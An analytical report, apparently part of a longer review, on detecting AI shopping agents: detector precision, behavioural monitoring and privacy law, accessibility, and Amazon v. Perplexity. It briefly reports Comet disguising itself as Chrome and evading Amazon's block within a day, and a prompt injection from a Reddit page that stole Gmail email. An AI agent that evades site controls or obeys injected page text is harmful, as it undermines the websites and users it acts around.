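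Akamai reports that the agents moved directly from one point to another and clicked, often with gaps of two to three seconds between mouse activity. The people whom the model misclassified as agents had mostly visited a page, clicked one link and left. Akamai considers these errors reasonable, because these people behaved much like agents, and expects further training to reduce them. It also suggests giving the classifier the average length of the pauses and how much they vary. That may do little for these visitors, since a visit with one click contains very few pauses to measure.

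Such visits are probably common. A passenger who wants to know a departure gate may open the airline's website, click "Flight status" and close the page. If the model mistakes the passenger for an agent after the visit ends, the airline overcounts agents but the passenger is unaffected. An airline that acts during the visit has a bigger problem, because every customer's record is this short after the first click.

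Akamai's description of its errors is more specific than anything Cloudflare has published about Precursor, but it is still a vendor's analysis of its own model. An airline deciding whether to block people would need an independent measurement of how often the model makes this mistake with ordinary customers.

### How common are agents?

The same error rate makes detection less reliable when agents are rare. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted agents with Telltale Bot, a detection service sold by his company, Quantable. Of 9.8 million visitors in the 30 days to late November, 0.2% were agents and 44% were other bots. Excluding those other bots, agents made up 0.35% of visitors, or about 1 in 300.

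Packer counts only AI assistants that use a real browser and can act for someone, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. A company that sells agent detection has an incentive to find many agents, so its low figure is more believable than a high one would be. But the service has only a few dozen customers, and Packer acknowledges that websites with a bot problem are more likely to sign up.

Other vendors publish figures that look much larger. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that "AI agents" made 1.25% of requests to the customers of DataDome, another detection company, in the year to June 2026. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they made nearly 25 billion requests in the following quarter. Half of those came from two Meta crawlers, which collect pages in bulk and don't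 make bookings for users. Agentic browsers, the category closest to Packer's, made 58.2 million requests in September.

Agentic browsers account for a roughly estimated less than 0.02% of requests to DataDome's customers, based on its annual figures. If the 52.7 billion AI requests it recorded over the year were 1.25% of the total, its customers received about 350 billion requests of all kinds in an average month.

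Even this figure isn't directly comparable with Packer's, because DataDome counts requests and Packer counts visitors. Loading one page can take dozens of requests for images and scripts, and an agent may load more or fewer pages than a person. Packer's service also detects only visitors whose browsers run scripts, so his totals exclude simple crawlers. He gives this as one reason he found 44% bots while Cloudflare reports more than 60%.

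Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* covers more than 5,000 websites and attributes 35% of their visits to bots. Agents that use a real browser are not among its 15 most active types of bot, the least active of which accounts for 0.2% of bot visits. Such agents would therefore make up less than 0.07% of all visits. MediaPost cites another vendor's figure of 2% of online traffic, which is far above all these figures for browsing agents, probably because it uses a broader definition.

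All these shares may soon be out of date. DataDome recorded almost five times as many requests from agentic browsers in September as in August. Muse made a third of the September requests, although it became fully available only on 22 September. Comet's traffic fell by 65% between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare expects that agents may soon overtake human browsing, but gives neither a date nor a figure for current traffic.

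### Counting agents with a detector

Nobody has an independent list of which visitors to live websites are agents, so these companies count what their detectors recognise. The result depends on the detector's errors as well as on the number of agents:

share flagged = recall × share of agents + false positive rate × share of people

Of the visitors that were not ordinary bots, Packer's service flagged 0.35% as agents. If it had a recall of 95% and no false positives, the true share of agents would be 0.37%. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share would be 0.26%. With a recall of 20% and no false positives, it would be 1.75%. If the service wrongly flagged 0.35% of people, there might have been no agents.

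That last case is absurd, since people do use these products, but it shows that the service can't have labelled more than about 0.35% of these people as agents. Otherwise it would have counted more agents than it did. There is no similar limit on how many agents it missed. The service identifies particular products, and many of these run in their developers' clouds, where they are easier to recognise. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks. An extension in a customer's own browser is harder to spot and could be missing from the count, as could a private agent that nobody has listed.

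Packer compares his result with a Microsoft study that used Clarity, its website analytics tool. The study found 5.2 million agent sessions on 230,511 websites and apps, or about 23 each. If each site or app had 10,000 sessions a month, agents would account for about 0.2% of them, and if each had 50,000, about 0.05%. This supports the view that recognisable agents are rare, but Clarity identified only ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so the number of agents it missed is unknown.

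### Why a 1% error rate is too high

Take Packer's figure at face value and imagine a million visitors, not counting ordinary bots. Of these, 3,500 are agents and 996,500 are people. A detector with a recall of 95% finds 3,325 of the agents. Its precision then depends almost entirely on its false positive rate:

| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged | Agents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
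| 1% | 9,965 | 3,325 | 25% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 3,325 | 77% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 3,325 | 97% |

There are 285 people for every agent, so if a detector wrongly flags 1% of people, three of every four visitors it flags are human. Even catching every agent would raise precision only to 26%, so the detector has to make fewer mistakes about people.

The agent-detection vendor cside reports that in controlled tests its mouse-movement model caught 98.2% of sessions run with plain Playwright, with a human false positive rate "under 1%". At Packer's share of agents, precision could be anywhere from about 26% to nearly 100%, depending on how far under 1% the true false positive rate is.

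Precision improves as agents become more common. If they made up 5% of visitors, the detector with the 1% error rate would have a precision of 83%. Precision may also vary by page. In the Microsoft study, 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout. If 5% of people did, 875 agents and about 50,000 people out of the million visitors would reach it, and precision there would be about 63%, compared with 25% among all visitors. This assumes that the error rate stays the same at the checkout, which is uncertain because many people there let the browser fill in their address.

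Agents that identify themselves have the opposite effect, because they leave fewer agents for the detector to find. Suppose that 2,800 of the 3,500 agents reliably identified themselves. The website would need behavioural telemetry only for the remaining 700. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would then flag 665 agents and about 1,000 people, for a precision of 40% instead of 77%. Keeping precision at 77% would require a lower false positive rate.

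### How many people a test needs

A small experiment cannot show that a detector is as accurate as the last two rows of the table require. For example, the perfect score that Wang and colleagues reported rests on only about 109 human visits. A classifier with a false positive rate of *f* has a (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁹ chance of making no mistakes on 109 independent human visits, and that chance falls to 5% when *f* is 2.7%. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score is therefore compatible with a false positive rate of up to 2.7%. Among the million visitors above, that rate would mean about 27,000 wrongly flagged people and a precision of 11%.

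The visits also weren't independent, because they came from at most 56 students, and a student who types or scrolls unusually would probably do so on every visit. If we count each student once, a perfect score is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%.

To rule out a false positive rate of 1% by the same standard, a detector would have to classify about 300 independent human visits without a mistake. Ruling out 0.1% would take about 3,000 visits, and 0.01% about 30,000. Websites that use Cloudflare or Akamai easily receive that many visits, but they don't know for certain which ones came from humans. University researchers can verify that their participants are human, but they can't afford to recruit 30,000 people.

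An airline could partly solve this problem by measuring precision directly. It could let a random sample of flagged visitors continue and ask them whether an AI assistant was helping with the booking. Xu and Malkin found that survey-taking agents usually admitted it when asked. A hundred honest answers would be enough to distinguish a precision of 25% from one of 77%. The airline still wouldn't know how many agents the detector had missed, and a ticket tout's agent might lie.

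### Matching the response to the cost of a mistake

A website can vary its response to flagged visitors according to the detector's score. An airline, for example, can act mildly on a moderate score and severely only on a very high one.

The mildest response is just to count the agents detected. With a false positive rate of 1%, the airline would report 13,290 agents when only 3,500 had visited, but no customer would notice the mistake. If the airline later measured its error rates, it could correct the total with the formula above.

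Lee and Elmore describe a planned Cloudflare feature that will put legitimate automated traffic, such as shopping agents, in a queue. A few seconds' wait per page would limit a program that copies thousands of fares but would do little to stop an agent buying four seats. Cloudflare observes, in the position paper that Rijo describes, that agents tolerate friction no person would. A delay may therefore drive away people who were wrongly flagged, while the agents stay in the queue.

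Asking for confirmation is more useful for purchases. The airline could send the price and flight details to the customer's phone before charging them. A person mistaken for an agent would lose a few seconds. If the visitor was an agent, its user could catch a wrong date or a fare above their limit. The message has to go somewhere the agent can't reach, since an agent with access to the customer's email could approve its own purchase. A CAPTCHA is a poor substitute, because some agents in the Inria study passed every defence, and a solved puzzle doesn't show that anyone agreed to the price.

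The airline can also limit particular actions. For example, it might let a flagged visitor search and pay as usual but hold no more than six unpaid seats. The limit wouldn't affect a family of four, but it would affect a teacher booking for a school trip. Some limits work just as well when they apply to everyone, so the airline doesn't need to detect agents to use them.

Mistakenly blocking a person is the most harmful error. If the detector mistook 1% of people for agents, the airline would block three people for every agent, and even at 0.01% it would block one person for every 33 agents. It therefore makes sense to block only on much stronger evidence than a behavioural score usually provides. Cloudflare already distinguishes requests that are "definitely automated", based on known bot fingerprints, from those that are "likely automated", based on a prediction. If an agent's operator cooperates,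 Cloudflare's customers can also act against one abusive user without affecting the agent's other users.

A block, like a refused bid in advertising, helps a bot's developer work out how to avoid detection. Lee and Elmore call this the "Bot Antibiotic Problem" and describe less predictable responses, which Cloudflare planned to release in late 2026. One is to choose at random whether to block, challenge or admit a suspected bot. Another is to lead it into an endless maze of generated pages or show it false prices and stock levels.

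These may work well against a scraper that the website has identified with near certainty, but they are a bad way to treat a visitor who merely looks automated. A passenger whom the airline wrongly blocks can at least see that something is wrong and phone the airline, but one who sees a false fare may believe it and fly with another airline. An agent would report the false fare to the customer who sent it.

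## What behavioural monitoring costs human visitors

Monitoring also burdens passengers whom the detector never flags. A website can't pick out agents without watching everyone, and Packer counts about 285 people for every agent. An airline that wants to record how one agent types therefore has to record the typing of several hundred customers.

### Who already records typing and mouse movement

In *Finding Behavioural Biometrics Scripts on the Web Using Dynamic Taint Analysis* (MADWeb workshop, NDSS security symposium, February 2026), Bara, Tariq and Hengartner measured how common such recording is. Behavioural biometrics scripts are page scripts that record how someone types and moves the mouse, usually so that a company can check whether the right person is using an account. Detecting agents is a different purpose but relies on much the same data, and the researchers' list of vendors includes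 HUMAN Security.

Vendors scramble the code of these scripts, which makes them hard to read. The researchers therefore used Foxhound, a modified version of Firefox that marks data and follows it through a program (dynamic taint analysis). They marked every keyboard and mouse event. Their crawler then clicked, typed and scrolled on each page, and Foxhound reported any marked data, or anything calculated from it, leaving the browser. The original Foxhound detected 3 of 15 known scripts, and the researchers' improved version detected 14.

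Analytics tools send out the same events, for instance to draw heatmaps of where visitors click or to replay a visit as a film. To separate the two kinds, the researchers trained five classifiers on 126 scripts they had labelled by hand, then checked every script that at least one classifier flagged. They could not always decide what a script was for, so they counted confirmed and possible cases separately:

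| Pages | Websites crawled | Confirmed | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pages, popular websites | 13,278 | 41 (0.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| Main pages, US banks | 462 | 3 (0.6%) | 0 |
| Login pages, US banks | 462 | 21 (4.5%) | 0 |
| Main pages, 500 of the popular websites | 500 | 3 (0.6%) | 8 (1.6%) |
| Login pages, the same 500 | 500 | 5 (1.0%) | 10 (2.0%) |
| Checkout pages, Shopify stores | 507 | 0 | 188 (37%) |
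| Checkout pages, other shops | 41 | 0 | 4 (10%) |

Banks clearly concentrate the scripts on their login pages. The difference is less certain for ordinary websites than the paper suggests, because the paper reports 8 possible cases among 500 main pages as 0.16%, when the correct figure is 1.6%. The Shopify figure comes from a single script that loads only at the checkout. The researchers strongly suspect that Shopify uses it against fraud, but found no documentation confirming this.

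The confirmed figures are probably too low for late 2026. The crawl took place in March and April 2025, more than a year before Cloudflare launched Precursor. It also failed on 3,515 of the popular websites, in some cases because the website identified the crawler as a bot. The websites that did so seem especially likely to monitor behaviour.

Websites outside that 0.3% also record typing and mouse movement, mostly for reasons other than security. On the main pages of the popular websites, Foxhound found 2,913 scripts that sent such data out of the browser, and the researchers confirmed only 50 of them as behavioural biometrics. Many of the rest belonged to heatmap, replay and analytics tools.

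Bara and colleagues found 19 companies with active behavioural biometrics scripts on their customers' websites, among them BioCatch, HUMAN and NuData, which Mastercard bought in 2017. Mastercard's Canadian branch supported the study. The researchers did not count how many websites send data to each company. Some large websites may keep the data to themselves, since 14 of the 25 possible cases among the popular websites were Amazon domains that all ran the same script. A visitor to an airline's website sees only the airline's name and would have trouble finding out whether the airline keeps the data or sends it to another company.

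### Recognising a person

Typing rhythm and mouse movement work as a security check because they differ from person to person. Bara and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that distinguished 112 people without error by how they typed. Another, which used mouse movement, accepted the wrong person 1.18% of the time and rejected the right one 1.96% of the time.

Those error rates are low enough to help confirm that an account's owner has logged in, but identifying an unknown visitor is much harder. If an airline compared the visitor's mouse movement with 100,000 stored profiles, an error rate of 1.18% would produce about 1,180 false matches. The comparison would still rule out nearly 99% of the profiles, and a network address or browser fingerprint might then identify the visitor.

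The records can also reveal things the visitor never meant to tell the airline. A script that logs which keys someone presses captures text they delete before sending the form. Parkinson's disease can change how long a person holds each key down, so records of key timing may hint at the disease.

Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025), in *Rethinking Fingerprinting*, tested recognition in a far larger crowd and from a different kind of behaviour, the choice of websites. Their data came from a security toolbar for Internet Explorer in Japan, with about 150,000 users on an average day between January 2019 and February 2021. For each person's day, they counted visits to each of the 10,000 most popular websites, giving less weight to websites that everyone visits. They trained a neural network on earlier days, then tested whether it could match a new day to the right person. The test imitates a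 tracking company trying to recognise people again after they delete their cookies.

With 150,000 candidates, the F1 score was only about 0.4, but the network ranked the right person among the ten likeliest candidates for more than 55% of the days and among the hundred likeliest for more than 69%. On average, it could rule out 94.6% of the candidates. In a test with 25,000 people, it identified the right person in 71.5% of cases when it combined 50 days of browsing per person.

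The first five page requests, which typically took between 15 and 60 seconds, removed 78% to 85% of visitors' anonymity. Browsing habits changed slowly enough that old data could still identify people. When the network relied on browsing from 540 days earlier, its F1 score fell from 0.57 to 0.34, still far better than guessing among 25,000 people.

An airline could not do this alone, because it sees only what visitors do on its own pages. Crichton and colleagues assumed a tracker that can see activity on many websites, such as an advertising network. A company that runs detection on thousands of websites could have a similar view. They had no data on typing, scrolling or mouse movement, but they expect that it would make people easier to identify. They also estimated that adding browser fingerprints would raise the F1 score to 0.869 for 100,000 people. That figure is theoretical, because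 they took the fingerprint results from another study and assumed that people's browsing habits are unrelated to their devices.

### What European law allows

In the EU, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires a website to get consent before it stores information on a visitor's device or reads information from it. Consent isn't required if this is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has explicitly requested or is needed solely to transmit a communication. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, interprets "reading" broadly. Under its 2024 guidelines, the rule can apply when a page script makes the browser send back information, even if the browser has only just produced it. A script that reports clicks and keystrokes would therefore normally fall under the rule.

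The exception for requested services covers some security measures. In a 2012 opinion, the authorities accepted that a website could set a cookie without consent to detect repeated failed logins, since this protects the service the visitor asked for. But the exception may not apply if the data also serve someone else's purposes. In March 2023 the French authority, the CNIL, fined the scooter-rental company Cityscoot €125,000. The decision mainly concerned the tracking of customers' locations, but the CNIL also objected that Cityscoot used Google's bot-detection tool reCAPTCHA without asking for consent. The tool sent device information to Google for analysis, so Cityscoot could not claim that it served only security. An airline would have the same problem if its detection company used customers' mouse movements to develop other products.

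The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies when the records relate to an identifiable person. It treats behavioural characteristics as biometric data if technical processing makes them capable of uniquely identifying someone. If the purpose is to identify that person, the stricter rules for sensitive data apply. A bank that compares a customer's typing with a stored profile probably meets both conditions. An airline that uses the same keystrokes only to tell people from agents probably does not, although it would if it later used them to recognise returning customers.

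The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and often entitles the person to human review. Having to solve an extra puzzle hardly counts as a significant effect, but being refused the last seat on a trip to a funeral might.

The EU may soon change the rule on devices through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its data laws. *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They want to keep the consent rule in the ePrivacy Directive but allow six exceptions, including one for technical security. Access without consent would have to be "solely related to and strictly necessary for" the purpose, and the website could not use the data for anything else.

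Detecting someone who is trying out stolen passwords fits that exception fairly well. It is less clear that recording every visitor to find harmless shopping agents would be "strictly necessary" for security. A Council of the EU (2026) draft that leaked in June also included a separate exception for preventing or detecting fraud, which would have given websites more freedom to monitor visitors. The October list, as Rijo reports it, does not include fraud as a separate item.

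None of this was law in late October. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, as Rijo (2026) notes in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Under the Council's version, if a visitor refused consent that a website needed for its monitoring, the website would have to wait four months before asking that visitor again.

### Wiretap suits in the United States

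The United States has no general equivalent of the ePrivacy rule, so visitors have sued under wiretap laws written for telephones. Some states, including California and Pennsylvania, require the consent of everyone in a conversation. The visitors argue that a website may record its own half of the exchange, but that the company supplying the recording script is an outsider listening in. California's law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so claims against a busy website can be large.

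Ashley Popa brought two of the best-known cases, both under Pennsylvania's law. In 2022 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived her suit against the retailer Harriet Carter Gifts and a marketing company whose code had tracked her on the retailer's website. The court held that the marketing company could have intercepted her communications even though her browser had sent them to it directly. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit dismissed her suit over Microsoft's Clarity, which had recorded her clicks and mouse movements on a pet-supply website. It compared the recording to a shop assistant watching customers in the aisles and found that she had not suffered the concrete harm required to sue in federal court.

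The second ruling helps websites, but it does not decide whether the recording was legal, and state courts can apply their own rules on who may sue. Federal judges in California have also disagreed about companies that record visits purely on a website's behalf. Some treat such a company as the website's tool, like a tape recorder, while others ask whether it could use the data for itself. Under the second approach, a detection company that pools data from all its customers faces more legal risk than one that keeps each customer's data separate.

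California's consumer privacy law is unusual in naming keystroke patterns or rhythms among its examples of biometric information, if they contain identifying information.

### Why a website might need the data anyway

This monitoring also protects human visitors. Suppose a thief logs in with a customer's password to spend her air miles. If the thief got the password through a fake login page, that page may also have copied her browser fingerprint. Bara and colleagues point out that the way she types and moves the mouse would be much harder to imitate. A hijacked account could harm her far more than having a few minutes of her keystrokes recorded.

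Consent works poorly for this purpose because thieves will refuse monitoring if they can. The opt-out that Bara and colleagues recommend has the same weakness unless the airline replaces the monitoring with another check, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. Bitkom (2026), a German association of digital companies, argues that neither fraud prevention nor cybersecurity should require consent.

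If the airline can't observe behaviour, it may instead ask every customer to solve a puzzle or confirm each step by phone, which would bother many people who would never have noticed the monitoring. Server logs can't replace this monitoring when an agent runs in the customer's own browser.

I find no answer to the point about thieves in the objections to monitoring, but it justifies less than websites may want to collect.

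Preventing theft is a reason to monitor the pages where a thief could do damage, such as the login and payment pages, but not to record someone who is only looking up a departure gate or to keep the records for marketing.

### Visitors who do not use a mouse

Several signs of an AI agent are also normal for people who use assistive technology. When someone moves through a form with the Tab key and presses Enter on a button, the browser reports a click with no pointer movement before it. Many screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, intercept key presses and activate the button themselves. Dictation software can insert a whole phrase at once, much as Claude for Chrome fills in a field. An eye tracker can make the pointer jump.

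No one knows how often detectors mistake these people for agents. The outside commentary on Precursor found no published error rates for them, and the Munich experiment could not have produced any for keyboard users because its human data were all mouse recordings. Its smallest detector relied on two features, and one of them, the number of pointer movements per second, is zero for someone who never uses a mouse.

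A detector with a low overall error rate can still misclassify everyone in a small group. If 0.5% of an airline's human visitors navigate by keyboard instead of mouse, a detector could flag all of them and nobody else, and its false positive rate would be only 0.5%. A test with 300 randomly chosen people would have a 22% chance of including no keyboard users, so the airline would do better to recruit them specifically. If the detector correctly classified about 60 of them in a row, the airline could rule out an error rate above 5% for this group with 95% confidence.

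Being wrongly flagged also has worse consequences for screen-reader users. A flagged visitor often gets a CAPTCHA, which screen-reader users have repeatedly ranked as the most troublesome feature of the web in surveys by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University. A puzzle that might delay a sighted customer by ten seconds could prevent a blind customer from booking. Since June 2025 the European Accessibility Act has required many online shops and passenger transport services to make their websites accessible, so an airline that shuts out screen-reader users may also have a legal problem.

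Making an exception for these visitors is difficult. Browsers deliberately don't tell websites whether someone uses a screen reader, because that would disclose a disability. If the airline inferred screen reader use from behaviour, it would be collecting health information about its customers, and agents that activate buttons in the same way could also be exempted. A safer response is one that a wrongly flagged person can easily get past, such as confirming the price by text message or phone call, whichever the customer prefers.

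### Collecting less

The simplest way to monitor fewer people is to record fewer pages. If 5% of people reach the checkout, as assumed earlier, an airline that ran its script only there would record about 50,000 of every million human visitors. It would lose the evidence from earlier in the visit, which matters because the UC Davis classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its full accuracy. It would also miss agents that copy fares and never try to buy, though a limit on the number of searches may work against those without any behavioural telemetry.

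The script can also send less data. Bara and colleagues recommend that it process the raw events in the browser and send only summaries, as some of the scripts they examined already do. To check for pasted text or unnaturally fast typing, for example, the airline could receive the average gap between keystrokes and a yes or no for pasting, without the letters the customer typed. Such a summary is much less useful for recognising a person, but it is also easier to fake. An agent's operator would have to invent only a few plausible numbers, and the server could no longer compare individual events, as Precursor does. Under the European guidelines, sending the summary would still count as reading from the device, so the airline would still need consent or an exception.

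Deleting data soon limits the harm a later leak or change of policy can do. The airline could delete the raw events when the visit ends and keep only the detector's decision and the reasons for it until the customer's deadline for complaining. This makes it harder to recheck old visits when a new kind of abuse appears, which is why the advertising industry looks back at least 14 days. But even a little stored data can identify people. In the study by Crichton and colleagues, one earlier day of browsing removed 84% to 95% of a person's anonymity.

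EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, wants the law to set such limits on any security exception. It proposes short retention periods and bans on data reuse, persistent identifiers and fingerprinting. The ban on fingerprinting would hurt detection most, since browser features made the UC Davis classifier faster and better at unfamiliar tasks.

Anonymous proof-of-personhood tokens would avoid behavioural records altogether. An organisation that has checked that someone is a real person issues tokens to that person's browser, which can later hand one to a website. Blind signatures prevent the organisation and the website from working out who spent which token. In a simplified version based on the RSA cryptosystem, the issuer has a public key (*n*, *e*) and a private key *d*. The browser picks a token *m* and a random number *r*, and the exchange goes as follows:

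1. The browser sends *m* · *r*ᵉ mod *n*, which hides *m* from the issuer.
2. The issuer signs it by raising it to the power *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ · *r* mod *n*.
3. The browser divides by *r* and is left with *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on *m*.
4. The website raises *m*ᵈ to the power *e*, gets *m* back and so knows that the signature is genuine.

The issuer has never seen *m* or its signature, so it can't recognise them if the website shares them. Privacy Pass, an internet standard published in 2024, includes tokens of this type. However, the issuer may check only that the browser runs on a genuine device, which is a weaker test than checking for a person.

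Tokens are better suited to limiting how much each person can do than to proving that a person is at the keyboard, since an agent in the customer's browser could use the customer's tokens. If an issuer gave everyone ten tokens a day and the airline asked for one per seat held without payment, a family could hold its four seats with or without an agent's help. A ticket tout who wanted 500 seats would need the daily tokens of 50 people. However, someone without an accepted phone or identity document might not get any tokens.

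## Who is visiting when an agent visits: Amazon v. Perplexity

A website that recognises an AI agent in a customer's account may want to keep it out, even though the customer sent it. The leading US case on whether the law will help is *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. Amazon sued Perplexity because its Comet browser was shopping in customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the customer, not Perplexity, was probably the one visiting Amazon. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the main US anti-hacking law to an AI agent, according to *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

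### How the dispute began

In November 2024 Perplexity offered its subscribers a feature called Buy with Pro, which ordered goods from Amazon through accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers might have trouble returning goods bought through someone else's account. According to Amazon, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms.

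Perplexity's Comet browser, launched in July 2025, shops through the customer's own Amazon account. The customer logs in and tells Comet's assistant what to buy, and the assistant finds the product and orders it. Amazon noticed within about four weeks and told Perplexity that agents in its store had to identify themselves. On 19 August, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet. Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which quotes Amazon's complaint at length.

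Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer sent a formal warning, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), and the company sued on 4 November. Perplexity answered with a blog post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation".

### What it took to find Comet

Comet sent the same browser name in its header as Google Chrome, so Amazon couldn't use that header to identify it. Amazon's complaint describes engineers spending "significant time" analysing network traffic and browser data to separate Comet's browser fingerprint from ordinary customers' activity. Kaba wrote that Amazon had to trace Comet and build security measures against it, then repeat the work when Comet got past them.

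Amazon was looking for one product that Perplexity advertised openly, an advantage websites often lack. Even so, Amazon's first barrier lasted less than a day. Kaba's letter gives no count of the Comet visits Amazon missed or the customers it mistook for Comet, so the dispute adds little to what is known about the accuracy of detection.

Amazon claimed damages of well over $260,000 but did not say how much of that it spent on detection. The trial judge found that staff had spent "numerous hours" building tools to block Comet and detect its return, and that this had cost significantly more than $5,000. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she called the evidence for this "essentially undisputed". A company must have lost at least $5,000 within a year to sue under the anti-hacking law, so in her view money spent on detecting an agent could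 help a website qualify to sue the agent's developer.

Amazon also complained that it has to find the ads Comet loaded and leave them off advertisers' bills, because it charges only for ads shown to people. Advertising fraud creates a similar problem.

### The injunction that never took effect

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can issue before trial if the plaintiff seems likely to win. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026), she found strong evidence that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Comet had also sent private account information to Perplexity's servers.

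She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures gathered people's updates from several social networks on one page and, with its users' consent, used their Facebook data to send promotional messages. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own.

Chesney barred Perplexity from using its agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and ordered it to destroy the customer data it had collected there. She refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover its possible losses. But she delayed the order for a week so Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. Customers could keep using Comet in their Amazon accounts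 throughout the appeal.

### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986, when it was worried about people breaking into computers. Under the part Amazon used, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses. Chesney's decision depended mainly on authorisation. The Ninth Circuit didn't need to decide whose permission counted, because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers.

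To access a computer, in this law, is to enter it. The judges therefore followed what happens when a customer asks Comet to buy something:

1. The browser, on the customer's machine, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant, which runs inside the browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
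4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers communicate with the customer's machine and never directly with Amazon's. The remaining possibility was that Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers by using the assistant as its tool, which the court also rejected. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The judges concluded that the assistant "is a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), and the person using it was the customer.

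This last step is the most open to argument. A burglar who sends a program into a bank's server has plainly accessed the server, even though the program is not a person. The question is therefore whose tool the assistant is. It could be the customer's, because the customer chose the task, or Perplexity's, because its model determined the clicks. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung said at the hearing in June that one could see the customer as giving Perplexity the key and Perplexity as going in. He said much of the case depended on the right analogy.

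The court had a further reason to prefer the other reading. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for private suits, and under the rule of lenity, judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had accessed the site illegally, the customers who asked it to shop for them might have been helping to commit a crime.

The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* by the route the messages took. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, an analysis by another law firm, Cooley, explains that Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

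Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason. That reason is harder to accept here because the law defines access more broadly, to include instructing a computer or causing input to it. Perplexity's servers arguably cause input to Amazon's when they send the assistant a command to press "Buy". The court said that liability still depends on which person accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the customer.

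The judges also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, including its argument that Comet might not choose the best price. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The suit therefore continues in the trial court without an injunction.

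### How far the ruling reaches

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws on the evidence so far. More evidence about how Comet works could change the result, and appeals courts elsewhere don't have to follow the decision. The judges wrote that they were not establishing a new legal regime for AI agents.

The result might also differ for an agent that runs in its developer's cloud, because the developer's own computers then connect to the website. A court might again decide that the customer is the visitor, since the customer still sets the task. But Cooley warns developers that agents carry more legal risk when they don't pass through the user's computer or when the developer has more control over them.

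Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the ruling to give developers a powerful incentive to run agents through users' own browsers and devices. This is unfortunate for websites, because these agents are in the safer legal position and, as the Inria experiment showed, leave the least evidence in a server log.

### Amazon's best case

Amazon does not object to all agents. Kaba wrote that an agent making purchases for a customer must operate openly, so that the shop can monitor it and restrict conduct that puts customers at risk. Amazon has good reason to care who is using an account, because it gives access to a person's order history and saved payment methods.

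Security risks strengthen this argument. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla engineer, describes a prompt injection attack on Comet that began on a Reddit page and ended with email stolen from the user's Gmail account. If a shop learned that attackers could make a certain agent order goods to the wrong address, it could hold that agent's orders until the customers confirmed them, but only if it could identify which orders came from that agent.

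The essay's author doubts that this explains the lawsuit, because ordinary browsers also have serious security flaws and shops don't sue browser makers for being slow to fix them. The comparison is fair but incomplete, since a flaw in an ordinary browser doesn't normally let the text of a product page decide what the customer buys.

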